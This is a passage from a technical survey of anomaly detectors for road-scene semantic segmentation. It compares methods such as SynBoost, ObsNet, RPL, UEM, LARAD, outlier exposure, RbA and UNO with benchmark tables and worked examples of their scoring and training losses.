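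Swapping labels imitates only one kind of failure, a whole object with a single wrong label. Di Biase and colleagues also train on the *void* regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies, with the labels that the network actually predicts for them. These regions include patchworks and objects that blend into the background.

They measured the contribution of each part on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, averaging over five training runs.

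| Version | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis, reimplemented | 6% | 48% |
| SynBoost without void examples or uncertainty maps | 15% | 63% |
| SynBoost without uncertainty maps | 39% | 64% |
| SynBoost without the final averaging | 58% | 66% |
| Full SynBoost | 55% | 40% |

The void examples made the largest difference to average precision. The final averaging lowered average precision slightly but greatly reduced FPR95, probably because the simple maps give high scores to some objects that the comparison network confidently misses.

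On the hidden test images, SynBoost reached an average precision of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8%, compared with 2.9% and 44.8% for softmax entropy. It did worse on more varied scenes. In their paper on residual pattern learning, Liu and colleagues list an FPR95 of 61.9% for SynBoost on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, compared with 25.9% for plain resynthesis. They attribute SynBoost's poor generalisation to its use of the segmentation output, which can be wrong.

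The bigger problem with using SynBoost in a car is that it takes about a second per image, as timed by Gummadi and colleagues. A lighter version with faster networks had an average precision of 36%, compared with 55% for the full version. SynBoost also compares the images at a quarter of their original width and height, so an obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to 5.

### Predicting mistakes from inside the network

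An observer network avoids the drawing step. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) trains one, ObsNet, to estimate the probability that each pixel's label is wrong. MEMOS learns to estimate the same probability from the label and entropy maps alone, while ObsNet also receives the photograph and the segmentation network's features from several depths. ObsNet's architecture resembles the segmentation network's.

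A good segmentation network makes few mistakes on its training images, so ObsNet has few examples to learn from. To create more during training, Besnier and colleagues make small, calculated changes to the pixels inside a randomly shaped region so that the frozen segmentation network mislabels that region. They can produce as many mislabeled regions as they want, and each covers only part of the scene, as an unknown object would. In use, ObsNet receives the unaltered photograph.

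Running ObsNet takes one extra forward pass, which requires about as much computation as the segmentation itself. That made it 21 times faster than Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, although Besnier and colleagues concede that doubling the computation isn't ideal for real-time use.

The results depend on the test set. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* compares ObsNet with the maximum softmax probability. On StreetHazards, ObsNet lowered FPR95 from 35.7% to 15.8% and had a higher AUPRC. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images, it raised AUPRC from 28.0% to 75.4%. On BDD-Anomaly, which contains real street photographs, it lowered FPR95 from 28.8% to 21.7%, but its AUPRC was less than half of the 4.5% that the softmax score achieved. ObsNet caught more of the difficult objects there, but it also gave many normal pixels its highest scores.

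Generated outliers help ObsNet more than provoked mistakes do, both in FPR95 and in the AUPRC figures from the previous section. Without provoked mistakes, FPR95 was 16.7% on StreetHazards and 19.5% on BDD-Anomaly, and the BDD-Anomaly figure was slightly better than with them. With generated outliers, FPR95 was 14.8% and 14.5%, and AUPRC on BDD-Anomaly rose slightly above that of the softmax score. The outliers are made by inserting the outlines of unfamiliar objects into label maps, labelling them *car* and having a generator draw the scene. The generator runs only during preparation of the training data, so it doesn't slow down the finished detector.

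ObsNet's pixel scores also don't outline objects precisely. Besnier's *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation* adds a detector that finds objects of any class and combines the pixel scores within each one, so every object gets a single anomaly score.

*FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) provides more evidence that internal features help to predict mistakes. Its failure detector uses the photograph, the logits and the segmentation network's encoder features. On Cityscapes it found mislabelled pixels with an average precision of 67.8%, compared with 50.3% for the maximum softmax probability and 55.5% for a detector based on resynthesis. FSNet isn't suitable for a finished network, because the last part of training adjusts the segmentation network and the detector together. The segmentation network in this test was also weak, with a mean IoU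 of only 30%. Rahman and colleagues measured mistakes in general, without separating out objects of unknown classes.

### Training with pasted objects

A detector can learn from pictures of objects that the network doesn't know, instead of from the network's natural or provoked mistakes. Liu and colleagues paste objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, into Cityscapes scenes. They leave out COCO images that contain Cityscapes classes, which leaves 46,751 images.

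The residual pattern learning (RPL) module reads the frozen network's intermediate features and calculates a correction. The network adds this correction to the features just before its final classification layers, which turn the result into a second set of logits. The anomaly score is the energy of these logits, smoothed over neighbouring pixels. The label map still comes from the uncorrected features.

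The training loss has different aims for normal and pasted pixels. On normal pixels, the corrected output should keep the frozen network's label and entropy. On pasted pixels, the loss is

max(−E, 0), where E is the energy of the corrected logits.

For the logits 4, 2 and 0, E is −4.14, so the loss is 4.14. If the correction changes all three logits to −2, E rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to zero. The module learns to lower the logits on unfamiliar objects and otherwise leave the output unchanged.

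Sending the correction through the frozen classifier seems important. When Liu and colleagues trained the same module as a separate anomaly classifier instead, its AUPRC on public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images was 32.6%, down from 56.9%. This is plausibly because the frozen classifier already recognises the familiar classes, so the module has less to learn.

Another part of the training is meant to help in unfamiliar surroundings. It makes the module produce similar features for an outlier object in a street scene and in its original COCO photograph, and different features for normal pixels. On RoadAnomaly, whose photographs come from many places, this raised AUPRC from 63.0% to 71.6% and lowered FPR95 from 30.7% to 17.7%.

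On the hidden Fishyscapes images, RPL reached an AUPRC of 96.0% on Static but only 54.0% on Lost and Found. The network's mean IoU on Cityscapes stayed at 82.46%. The module has 30.9 million parameters, and its reported running time is 0.22 seconds per image.

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, use a much smaller module, with 788,000 parameters compared with 101 million in their segmentation network. They build that network on DINOv2, a large model that learned general visual features from a huge set of unlabelled photographs. After training the segmentation part on Cityscapes, they freeze the whole network and add the Unknown Estimation Module (UEM), which learns from pasted COCO objects to distinguish outliers from normal pixels.

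The score combines the module's two outputs with the largest logit of the frozen network:

s = ln p_out − ln p_in − maxₖ zₖ.

The last term is the maximum logit score, and the first two can separate pixels with the same maximum logit. Suppose a road pixel and a dog pixel labelled *road* both have a maximum logit of 12. If the module gives p_out = 0.01 and p_in = 0.99 for the road pixel, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the dog pixel, their scores are −16.6 and −9.8, so the dog pixel ranks as more anomalous.

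Nayal and colleagues tested the parts of the score on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images. For this test, the segmentation network estimated how common each feature vector is within each class. That estimate alone gave an average precision of 15.0%, and the module's outlier estimate alone gave 63.5%. The full score gave 79.0%, with an FPR95 of 1.6%.

The features also matter a lot. With Swin, a more conventional network trained on labelled images, the full score reached only 43.5%. Someone with an already trained network can therefore expect results closer to Swin's, unless that network uses DINOv2 or they have enough computing power to run DINOv2 alongside it.

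### Familiar things in unfamiliar places

A detector trained on pasted COCO objects may learn to look for unusual textures, because the objects are new in appearance. In *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead pasted the same ordinary patch into different parts of a street image and found that the network's entropy inside the patch changed with its surroundings. Ordinary material can therefore serve as an anomaly if it is in the wrong place.

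SLEEG is a small detector head that reads the features of a frozen network. Its training images are Cityscapes scenes with irregular patches from other Cityscapes images pasted in at random. Some parts of a patch may fit their new surroundings, such as a piece of road that lands on a road. Training therefore uses the detector's own scores to split the pasted pixels into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, treats only the high-scoring group as anomalous, and ignores the low-scoring group.

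Tu and colleagues kept the network the same, so their experiments compare training signals fairly cleanly. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, training on void regions gave an average precision of 47.3%. Irregular patches gave 61.9%, and discarding the parts that fit raised this to 70.9%. Square patches without that step gave 45.7%, probably because the detector learned to recognise squares.

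LARAD (Mu et al., July 2026) uses whole objects instead of patches. Mu and colleagues created Logic-6K, a dataset of more than 6,000 images, by placing objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes on the road and removing implausible results by hand, such as objects floating in the air. The objects match the scene in texture and lighting, so their position is the main clue that something is wrong. LARAD also trains on pasted COCO objects and on KITTI-AR, a dataset with realistic road anomalies.

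The segmentation network divides the image into small patches and computes features for each. LARAD freezes this network and adds a branch to it.

1. Calculate an uncertainty map, one minus the largest class probability at each pixel, and add features of this map to the patch features.
2. Mark every patch with an uncertainty above 0.1 as suspicious.
3. Connect each patch to others within a certain distance and let them exchange information, so that a patch's features also reflect what is around it. A *graph attention network* learns how much weight to give each neighbour.
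4. Use a set of learned *queries* to collect evidence of anomalies from the suspicious patches. The attention weights of all other patches are zero for these queries.
5. Turn the queries into masks that outline the anomalous objects.

The second and fourth steps could weaken detection of confidently mislabelled objects. If the network gives *road* a probability of 0.95 everywhere on a dog, the uncertainty is 0.05 and none of the dog's patches is marked as suspicious. The queries then receive no information directly from those patches, although some may arrive through neighbouring ones. On RoadAnomaly, marking every patch as suspicious lowered average precision from 94.1% to 93.3%, so the restriction helps slightly overall, but this test doesn't measure its effect on the most confidently mislabelled objects.

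Removing the exchange between neighbours lowered average precision to 92.3% and raised FPR95 from 4.0% to 6.1%. LARAD also improved with more training data, from 89.4% with COCO objects alone to 92.1% after adding KITTI-AR and 94.1% after adding Logic-6K.

Its results are excellent on most test sets, with one clear exception. The table compares it with PixOOD, which models the DINOv2 features of normal data and uses no example anomalies.

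| Test set | AP, LARAD | AP, PixOOD | FPR95, LARAD | FPR95, PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track | 96.59% | 68.88% | 2.51% | 54.33% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track | 90.61% | 88.90% | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.13% | 96.39% | 3.96% | 4.30% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 77.81% | 93.55% | 11.58% | 0.54% |

The PixOOD figures may come from more than one version of the detector. A single version would be unlikely to do so well on RoadAnomaly and so badly on the anomaly track, which extends the same dataset.

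Mu and colleagues call the gap on Fishyscapes Lost and Found an expected trade-off. They argue that LARAD's reliance on scene layout makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common in that set. The results for UEM fit this explanation. UEM also uses DINOv2 features but doesn't model layout, and on the same test it had a similar average precision (79.0%) and a much lower FPR95 (1.6%).

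Another reason could be that LARAD resizes images to 1024 × 1024 pixels, which halves the width of a Fishyscapes image. An obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to 10 pixels and may fall within a single patch. UEM instead moves a window across the image at its training resolution. Mu and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. Small size can't be the whole problem, since LARAD produced very few false alarms on the obstacle track, where many objects are also small.

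LARAD can also raise false alarms when the surroundings are new. Mu and colleagues show that it wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, and say that neither their texture nor their position appeared in the training scenes. LARAD processes about 14 images per second on an RTX 4090 graphics card, considerably faster than SynBoost, though the two were timed on different hardware.

### How the training examples limit each detector

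All of these detectors learn from substitutes for the objects that they will meet in use.

| Detector | Examples of anomalies in training | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis | Known objects with swapped labels | Objects that the network splits into patches |
| SynBoost | Swapped labels and void regions | Small objects, and known objects in the wrong place |
| ObsNet | Regions that the network mislabels | Known objects in the wrong place |
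| RPL, UEM | Pasted COCO objects | Known objects in the wrong place |
| SLEEG | Pieces of street scenes in the wrong place | New objects that fit their surroundings |
| LARAD | COCO objects, realistic anomalies and relocated street objects | Very small, isolated obstacles |

The main gap in these detectors is a familiar object in an unusual place, such as a child in the driving lane. If the network correctly labels the child *person*, resynthesis draws a person there, and the result differs little from the original image. ObsNet is trained to give correct labels a low score, so it should leave the child unflagged however good its features are. RPL and UEM are trained on scenes where people appear only as normal content, so they will probably miss the child too.

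Logic-6K is a step towards closing this gap, but it may not close it completely. Mu and colleagues mention objects annotated as *static* as a source for it. In Cityscapes, that label covers miscellaneous things outside the 19 classes, so the network has no correct label for them wherever they appear. Their tests also don't separately score familiar objects in the wrong place. The gain from 92.1% to 94.1% was on RoadAnomaly, where most anomalies are new kinds of objects.

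A detector can look better than it is when its training objects closely resemble the test objects. RPL was trained with objects from COCO, and Tu and colleagues point out that the objects pasted into the Static images resemble these. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, RPL had an average precision of 96.0% on Static, against 68.9% for SLEEG, which had no such objects in training and used a weaker segmentation network. On the real obstacles in Lost and Found, SLEEG did better, with 59.7% against 54.0%. RPL still had the lower FPR95 there, 2.3% against 6.7%, so training on COCO objects did help with the obstacles that were hardest to detect.

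## Retraining the network with example anomalies

A detector added to a finished network has to work with whatever that network computes. The main alternative is to retrain the network so that a simple threshold on its output works better. In this method, called *outlier exposure*, the network continues training on street images along with examples of things it should not recognise. This usually requires no extra model at run time, but it changes the label map as well as the anomaly scores, so the network needs testing again on its main task.

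### Training for high entropy

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk start from a network trained on Cityscapes and continue training it with a loss that has two terms:

L = (1 − λ) · average of [−ln p_y] over street pixels + λ · average of [−(1/K) Σⱼ ln pⱼ] over outlier pixels.

Here p_y is the softmax value of the correct class, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is a cross-entropy too, but its target gives every class an equal share of 1/K. Rewriting it shows why it raises entropy:

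−(1/K) Σⱼ ln pⱼ = ln K + Σⱼ (1/K) ln[(1/K) / pⱼ].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output. It is never negative and is zero only when every pⱼ equals 1/K, so the outlier term is smallest exactly where softmax entropy is largest.

For the example pixel with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the outlier term is 2.14, and its minimum is ln 3 = 1.10. The term's gradient with respect to logit j is pⱼ − 1/K, which is 0.53 for road, −0.22 for sidewalk and −0.32 for car. A training step therefore lowers the road logit and raises the other two.

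Maximising entropy directly would have the same optimum as the outlier term but would work less well on confident mistakes, because the gradient of entropy, −pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H), is almost zero when one softmax value is close to 1. In that case, the gradient of the outlier term is close to its largest possible value.

The outlier examples are the same filtered COCO photographs used to train the residual pattern learning module. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk used whole photographs instead of pasting objects into street images. They trained for four rounds with λ = 0.9, mixing 297 of the photographs with the 2,975 street images in each round. They also retrained a weaker network, DualGCNNet.

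| Network and test set | AUPRC, before → after | FPR95, before → after | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, Lost and Found | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| DualGCNNet, Lost and Found | 0.36 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepLabV3+, Fishyscapes validation | 0.28 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| DualGCNNet, Fishyscapes validation | 0.07 → 0.38 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.80 → 0.76 |

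The weaker network improved less on Lost and Found, and its segmentation quality dropped more. It also trained for 11 rounds with λ = 0.25, so its weakness may not explain these differences.

The improvement looks smaller when errors are counted by object instead of by pixel. With a plain entropy threshold, the retrained DeepLabV3+ network's lowest error total on Lost and Found was 940 (327 false alarms and 613 missed objects, at a threshold of 0.6), compared with 1,242 for the original network. Retraining thus removed 24% of the errors, whereas the meta classifier alone removed 43%. At a threshold of 0.7, retraining cut missed objects from 1,511 to 879, but at 0.3 it cut them only from 218 to 191 and added 719 false alarms. Retraining probably raises entropy mostly on objects that already had a few uncertain pixels. Each additional uncertain pixel on these objects would improve AUPRC, but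 few more objects would be detected because one such pixel was already enough for a hit.

### Raising the energy

The outlier term pushes the logits towards each other but doesn't determine their level. Three logits of 2 and three logits of −2 satisfy it equally well, although their energies are −3.10 and 0.90. An alarm based on energy or the maximum logit works better if training also lowers the logits on outliers.

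Energy-based retraining aims for that directly. The derivative of the energy E with respect to logit j is −pⱼ, so raising E for the example pixel lowers the logits in the proportions 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest logit falls fastest at first, and the others fall faster as the gap narrows.

The best-known method of this kind is PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning), from 2022. It pastes COCO objects into street scenes and trains the network to give their pixels high energy. As Yan and Elger describe it, PEBAL also adds an abstention class, which the network can assign to a pixel instead of a known class. The penalty for abstaining depends on the pixel's energy.

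PEBAL's average precision varies widely between benchmarks. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, it was 92.4% for Static, where the anomalies are also pasted objects, but 44.2% for Lost and Found, where the obstacles are real. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track it was only 5.0%, while maximum softmax probability reached 15.7% without any retraining.

### Regions that no known class claims

Entropy maximisation and PEBAL both retrain networks that classify each pixel separately. Most later methods retrain networks that predict whole regions, usually Mask2Former.

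Mask2Former typically has 100 *queries*, learned vectors that each propose one region. Query i produces a mask mᵢ, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region. It also produces one set of class probabilities pᵢₖ for the region as a whole, including a probability for "no object". The score of class k at a pixel adds up the evidence from all the regions:

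Lₖ = Σᵢ mᵢ pᵢₖ.

The network computes each mask separately, so the mask values at a pixel don't have to sum to one. If they are all low, the pixel's class scores are all close to zero, which can't happen with softmax scores.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, tested how independent the queries are. They found the query that specialised in each class, hid all the others and measured how well it segmented that class alone. Most classes hardly suffered, although rare ones such as train, truck and bus did. Each query thus behaves much like a separate detector for one class. RbA stands for "rejected by all", and its anomaly score is

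s = −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ),

where tanh keeps each class's contribution below 1. The made-up values below compare this score with the maximum logit score, which here is −maxₖ Lₖ.

| Pixel | Road | Sidewalk | Car | Maximum logit score | RbA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.77 |
| Kerb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
| Cardboard box | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

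Both scores rank the box as most anomalous. The maximum logit method gives the kerb an anomaly score about halfway between those of the road and the box. RbA adds the kerb's two moderate class scores together, so the kerb is rated as normal as the road. This removes much of the cause of false alarms along borders.

Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, isolated the effect of predicting regions. They combined the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, with either a pixel classifier or Mask2Former's region decoder, and trained neither version on example anomalies. Switching from the pixel classifier to the region decoder raised average precision from 2.5% to 52.0% on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images and from 49.3% to 66.7% on RoadAnomaly. Mean IoU on Cityscapes was almost the same for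 both versions.

Predicting regions also reduces fragmentation, because all the pixels in a region share its class probabilities and the score varies within the region only where the mask does. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) presents Mask2Anomaly, a method built on Mask2Former. It had a segment-level F1 of 69.8% on the obstacle track, compared with 48.5% for entropy maximisation. An unmodified Mask2Former reached only 4.8%, so the architecture alone isn't enough. The outline of an unfamiliar object can also still be ragged, because the object is detected as the area that the known regions leave uncovered, and any ragged edges on the neighbouring masks become part of its outline.

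The network can also confidently assign a region containing an unknown object to a known class. Without example anomalies, Grcić and colleagues' method had an average precision of 76.3% on the anomaly track. Its false positive rate was only 20% at a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous pixels, but 93.9% at one that caught 95% (FPR95). The network scored the last few per cent of anomalous pixels as almost entirely normal. Grcić and colleagues attribute such failures to objects that resemble a known class.

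### Teaching regions to leave an object alone

Example anomalies help a mask-based segmentation network avoid placing confident masks over unfamiliar objects. Grcić and colleagues paste objects into street scenes and label them void. The usual training loss already penalises any mask that covers these objects. An ordinary pixel classifier couldn't learn from such labels because its loss ignores void pixels.

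For RbA, Nayal and colleagues add the loss (max(0, 5 − s))² on pasted pixels. Since s can't exceed zero, the loss never reaches zero and keeps pushing the scores of all the known classes towards zero. They used only 300 COCO images and retrained 0.21% of the network's weights. On RoadAnomaly, average precision rose from 78.5% to 85.4%, while mean IoU on Cityscapes stayed at about 82.2%.

Mask2Anomaly also trains the known-class scores to be low on pasted objects. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, removing this training reduced average precision from 69.4% to 35.1% and raised FPR95 from 9.5% to 87.1%. The method also sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently predicts background other than road, such as sky or vegetation. This step cut FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5%, but it would miss an animal that the network confidently labels *vegetation*.

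UNO goes further and gives the example anomalies a class of their own. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, score each region by

s = P(outlier class) − maxₖ P(known class k),

and then pass the scores on to the pixels through the masks. A car with values of 0.02 and 0.90 scores −0.88. An object that resembles the training examples might have 0.90 and 0.05, and score 0.85. An object that resembles neither might have 0.20 and 0.30. Its score of −0.10 is still far above the car's, because no known class has a high probability.

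The uncertainty part of the score raises false alarms at borders, while the outlier class flags some familiar objects as anomalies. On RoadAnomaly, average precision was 66.2% with uncertainty alone, 80.4% with the outlier class alone and 88.5% with both. The retraining took 30 minutes on three graphics cards, after 48 hours of ordinary training.

### Standings in 2025 and 2026

The table shows results on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan test images, as average precision / FPR95 in per cent. "Retrains" means the method changes the segmentation network to improve detection. Most figures come from a July 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues, and others from the RbA and UNO papers. The figures for maximum softmax probability and VL-Anomaly, which compares image features with text descriptions of the known classes, come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*.

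| Method | Year | Retrains | Adds a module | Outlier images | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2016 | No | No | No | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Entropy maximisation | 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| PEBAL | 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| RbA, score only | 2022 | No | No | No | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.8 / 3.3 |
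| RbA, retrained | 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
| Maskomaly | 2023 | No | No | Only to choose regions | 93.4 / 6.9 | Not reported |
| UNO, generated outliers | 2024 | Yes | No | Generated | 96.1 / 2.3 | 89.0 / 0.6 |
| UNO, real outliers | 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | Yes | No | Generated | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 |
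| UEM | 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.10 |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | Varies | Yes | Varies | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 |
| PixOOD | 2026 | No | Yes | No | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.30 |
| VL-Anomaly | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 95.1 / 3.5 | 91.0 / 0.6 |
| LARAD | 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |

(OoDDINO refines the scores of another detector, so two of its entries depend on that detector.)

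Retraining isn't necessary for a top result, since UEM and LARAD leave the segmentation network frozen. Training on outlier images seems to help, as the two RbA rows show, but it isn't essential either. Maskomaly, the method that Yan and Elger built on, reached 93.4% on the anomaly track without it, although it needs some images with labelled anomalies to choose which of Mask2Former's regions to treat as suspicious. Yan and Elger's training-free method isn't in the table because they tested it on the benchmark's public validation images, of which there are only 10 for one track and 30 for the other. Results on these images aren't comparable with results on the hidden ones, since the maximum softmax score reaches 43.4% on the obstacle validation images and 15.7% on the hidden obstacle images.

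The methods in the table use different base networks, so their results don't show how much each detector contributes. UEM and LARAD build on DINOv2, and UNO's base network was trained on a second street dataset as well as Cityscapes. When Nayal and colleagues retrained RbA with five backbones, its average precision on RoadAnomaly ranged from 52.0% to 85.4%. ODIN, a scoring method from 2017, has an average precision of 33.1% on the anomaly track in older comparisons and 91.5% in the VL-Anomaly paper, presumably because the newer result uses a much better network.

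Nayal and colleagues also compared several methods on one Mask2Former network, which is a fairer test.

| Method | Mean IoU, Cityscapes | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, no retraining | 82.3% | 77.3% / 16.9% | 58.5% / 22.1% |
| PEBAL | 75.3% | 79.0% / 7.2% | 62.7% / 25.6% |
| RbA, retrained | 82.2% | 85.4% / 6.9% | 70.8% / 6.3% |

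PEBAL's average precision on RoadAnomaly was 45.1% with its original network, so most of the rise to 79.0% comes from the new base network. PEBAL's retraining added less than two points of average precision on RoadAnomaly and lowered mean IoU by seven points. It more than halved FPR95 there but raised it on Lost and Found.

### Do the examples limit what the network can detect?

Nobody can collect examples of every anomaly, so outlier exposure may only help a network recognise the kinds its designers thought of. Delić and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards objects that look like the examples. To test it in an extreme case, they trained a network on street images in which the only anomalies were pasted pieces of sea, cut from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. They then tested the network on street images with either sea or chairs pasted in.

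| Score | AP on sea | AP on chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, before retraining | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Uncertainty, after training on sea | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| Outlier class, after training on sea | 95.4% | 76.2% |
| Both combined (UNO) | 96.7% | 82.3% |

The bias is real. The outlier class was 19 points worse on chairs than on sea, and the combined score was 14 points worse. But training only on sea raised average precision on chairs from 11.9% to 82.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the objection. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the chairs were also pasted in and the network may have learned to detect cut edges or mismatched lighting.

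Tests on real photographs avoid this problem. Grcić and colleagues, and later Delić and colleagues, varied the source of the example anomalies while testing on the same real ones. The sources included patches cut from other street images, which contain no unknown objects chosen by a designer, and a generative model trained to produce samples at the edge of the familiar data. The table gives average precision / FPR95 in per cent.

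| Training examples | Lost and Found, Grcić | Lost and Found, UNO | RoadAnomaly, Grcić | RoadAnomaly, UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street patches | 77.0 / 10.1 | 67.2 / 62.5 | 69.7 / 8.8 | 86.5 / 7.6 |
| Generated patches | 80.6 / 4.5 | 74.5 / 6.9 | 68.9 / 8.4 | 82.4 / 9.2 |
| ADE20K objects | 81.5 / 4.2 | 81.8 / 1.3 | 69.4 / 7.7 | 88.5 / 7.4 |

On RoadAnomaly, training with street patches worked nearly as well as training with real objects, so the network doesn't need training examples that resemble the animals and rocks in that set. Real objects helped more on the small obstacles of Lost and Found, particularly in the hardest cases. They also helped more on the hidden Fishyscapes images, where UNO had an FPR95 of 2.7% with real objects and 55.1% with generated ones.

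Some of the advantage of training with real objects may come from their similarity to the test anomalies. Grcić and colleagues warn that example datasets can overlap with the test anomalies and make a method look better than it is. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk say their COCO photographs don't include pylons or styrofoam, which appear in the tests, but do include cats, which share features with the dogs in the tests.

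The variety of the examples also matters. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk report that earlier methods, which used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as examples, failed to generalise to Lost and Found and Fishyscapes, and they blame the lack of diversity in those objects. It therefore makes sense to choose a broad set of examples, from more than one source if possible.

Even a broad set of example anomalies can have a systematic gap. The usual filtering removes every COCO photograph that contains a person or a car, so both a retrained network and the added modules that learn from pasted COCO objects will probably miss a child in the driving lane.

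## Choosing a detector when one verdict per image is enough

A classifier that gives one answer per image produces no label map, so a detector can't check whether a prediction fits its surroundings. The classifier's output may also contain little beyond the usual confidence score. With two classes, the softmax output is (p, 1 − p), a single free number, so maximum softmax probability and entropy rank all images in the same order. With more classes, the output contains more numbers but still no information about shape or position. A learned detector needs the image or the network's internal features to do much better than these scores.

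### Two early learned detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the maximum softmax baseline and, in the same paper, a learned detector called the *abnormality module*, which they built in three steps.

1. Train a classifier together with a decoder, an extra branch that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features.
2. Freeze the classifier and the decoder.
3. Train a small network to tell normal training examples from distorted copies. Its inputs include the softmax values and the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

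One test of the module used a network that recognises speech sounds. The distorted training copies contained artificial noise, while the test recordings contained either real noise, from places such as airports and restaurants, or Chinese speech. The module reached an average AUROC of 97%, compared with 80% for the maximum softmax probability. But the network's error rate was 29.7% on clean speech and only 30.4% on distorted speech. The module therefore detected new conditions that hardly affected the network's accuracy, which is of little use to someone who wants to catch mistakes.

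ConfidNet detects a classifier's mistakes. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) train it to estimate the *true-class probability*, the softmax value of the correct class. If the softmax values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.6 whether or not the answer is right, but the true-class probability is 0.6 if the first class is correct and 0.3 if the second is. The answer must be right if the true-class probability is above 1/2, because no other class can have more, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because some other class must have more. Between those bounds the answer can be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that the values for right and wrong answers overlapped very little in practice.

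Nobody knows the correct class when the network is in use, so ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability from the classifier's features. It has five small layers, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability while the classifier stays frozen. Corbière and colleagues then fine-tune a copy of the feature layers for ConfidNet, while the classifier keeps using the original layers. The table shows AUPRC for detecting the classifier's mistakes.

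| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 37.7% | 38.2% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 46.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| CamVid street scenes, per pixel | 48.5% | 49.4% | 50.5% |

The gain is large only on the digits. One difficulty, as with ObsNet, is that an accurate network makes few mistakes for the detector to learn from. Training ConfidNet on held-out images didn't solve this, because the held-out set was small. On the digits, using held-out images lowered AUPRC from 57.3% to 33.4%. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right about 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones, it raised AUPRC by 0.2 points. Held-out data therefore helps only if it contains enough mistakes. A larger detector doesn't seem to help either, since *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*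 (2020) reports that adding layers to ConfidNet left its performance unchanged.

An image of an unknown class has no true-class probability, since the correct class isn't one of the classifier's classes. ConfidNet can detect such an image only if its features resemble those of ordinary mistakes. This is also the main limitation of meta classifiers for segmentation.

### Does anything beat plain softmax?

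Researchers had mostly tested detectors of mistakes and detectors of unfamiliar images separately, with different measures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds on the same tasks. The test images included familiar images, new subtypes of known classes, corrupted images and new classes.

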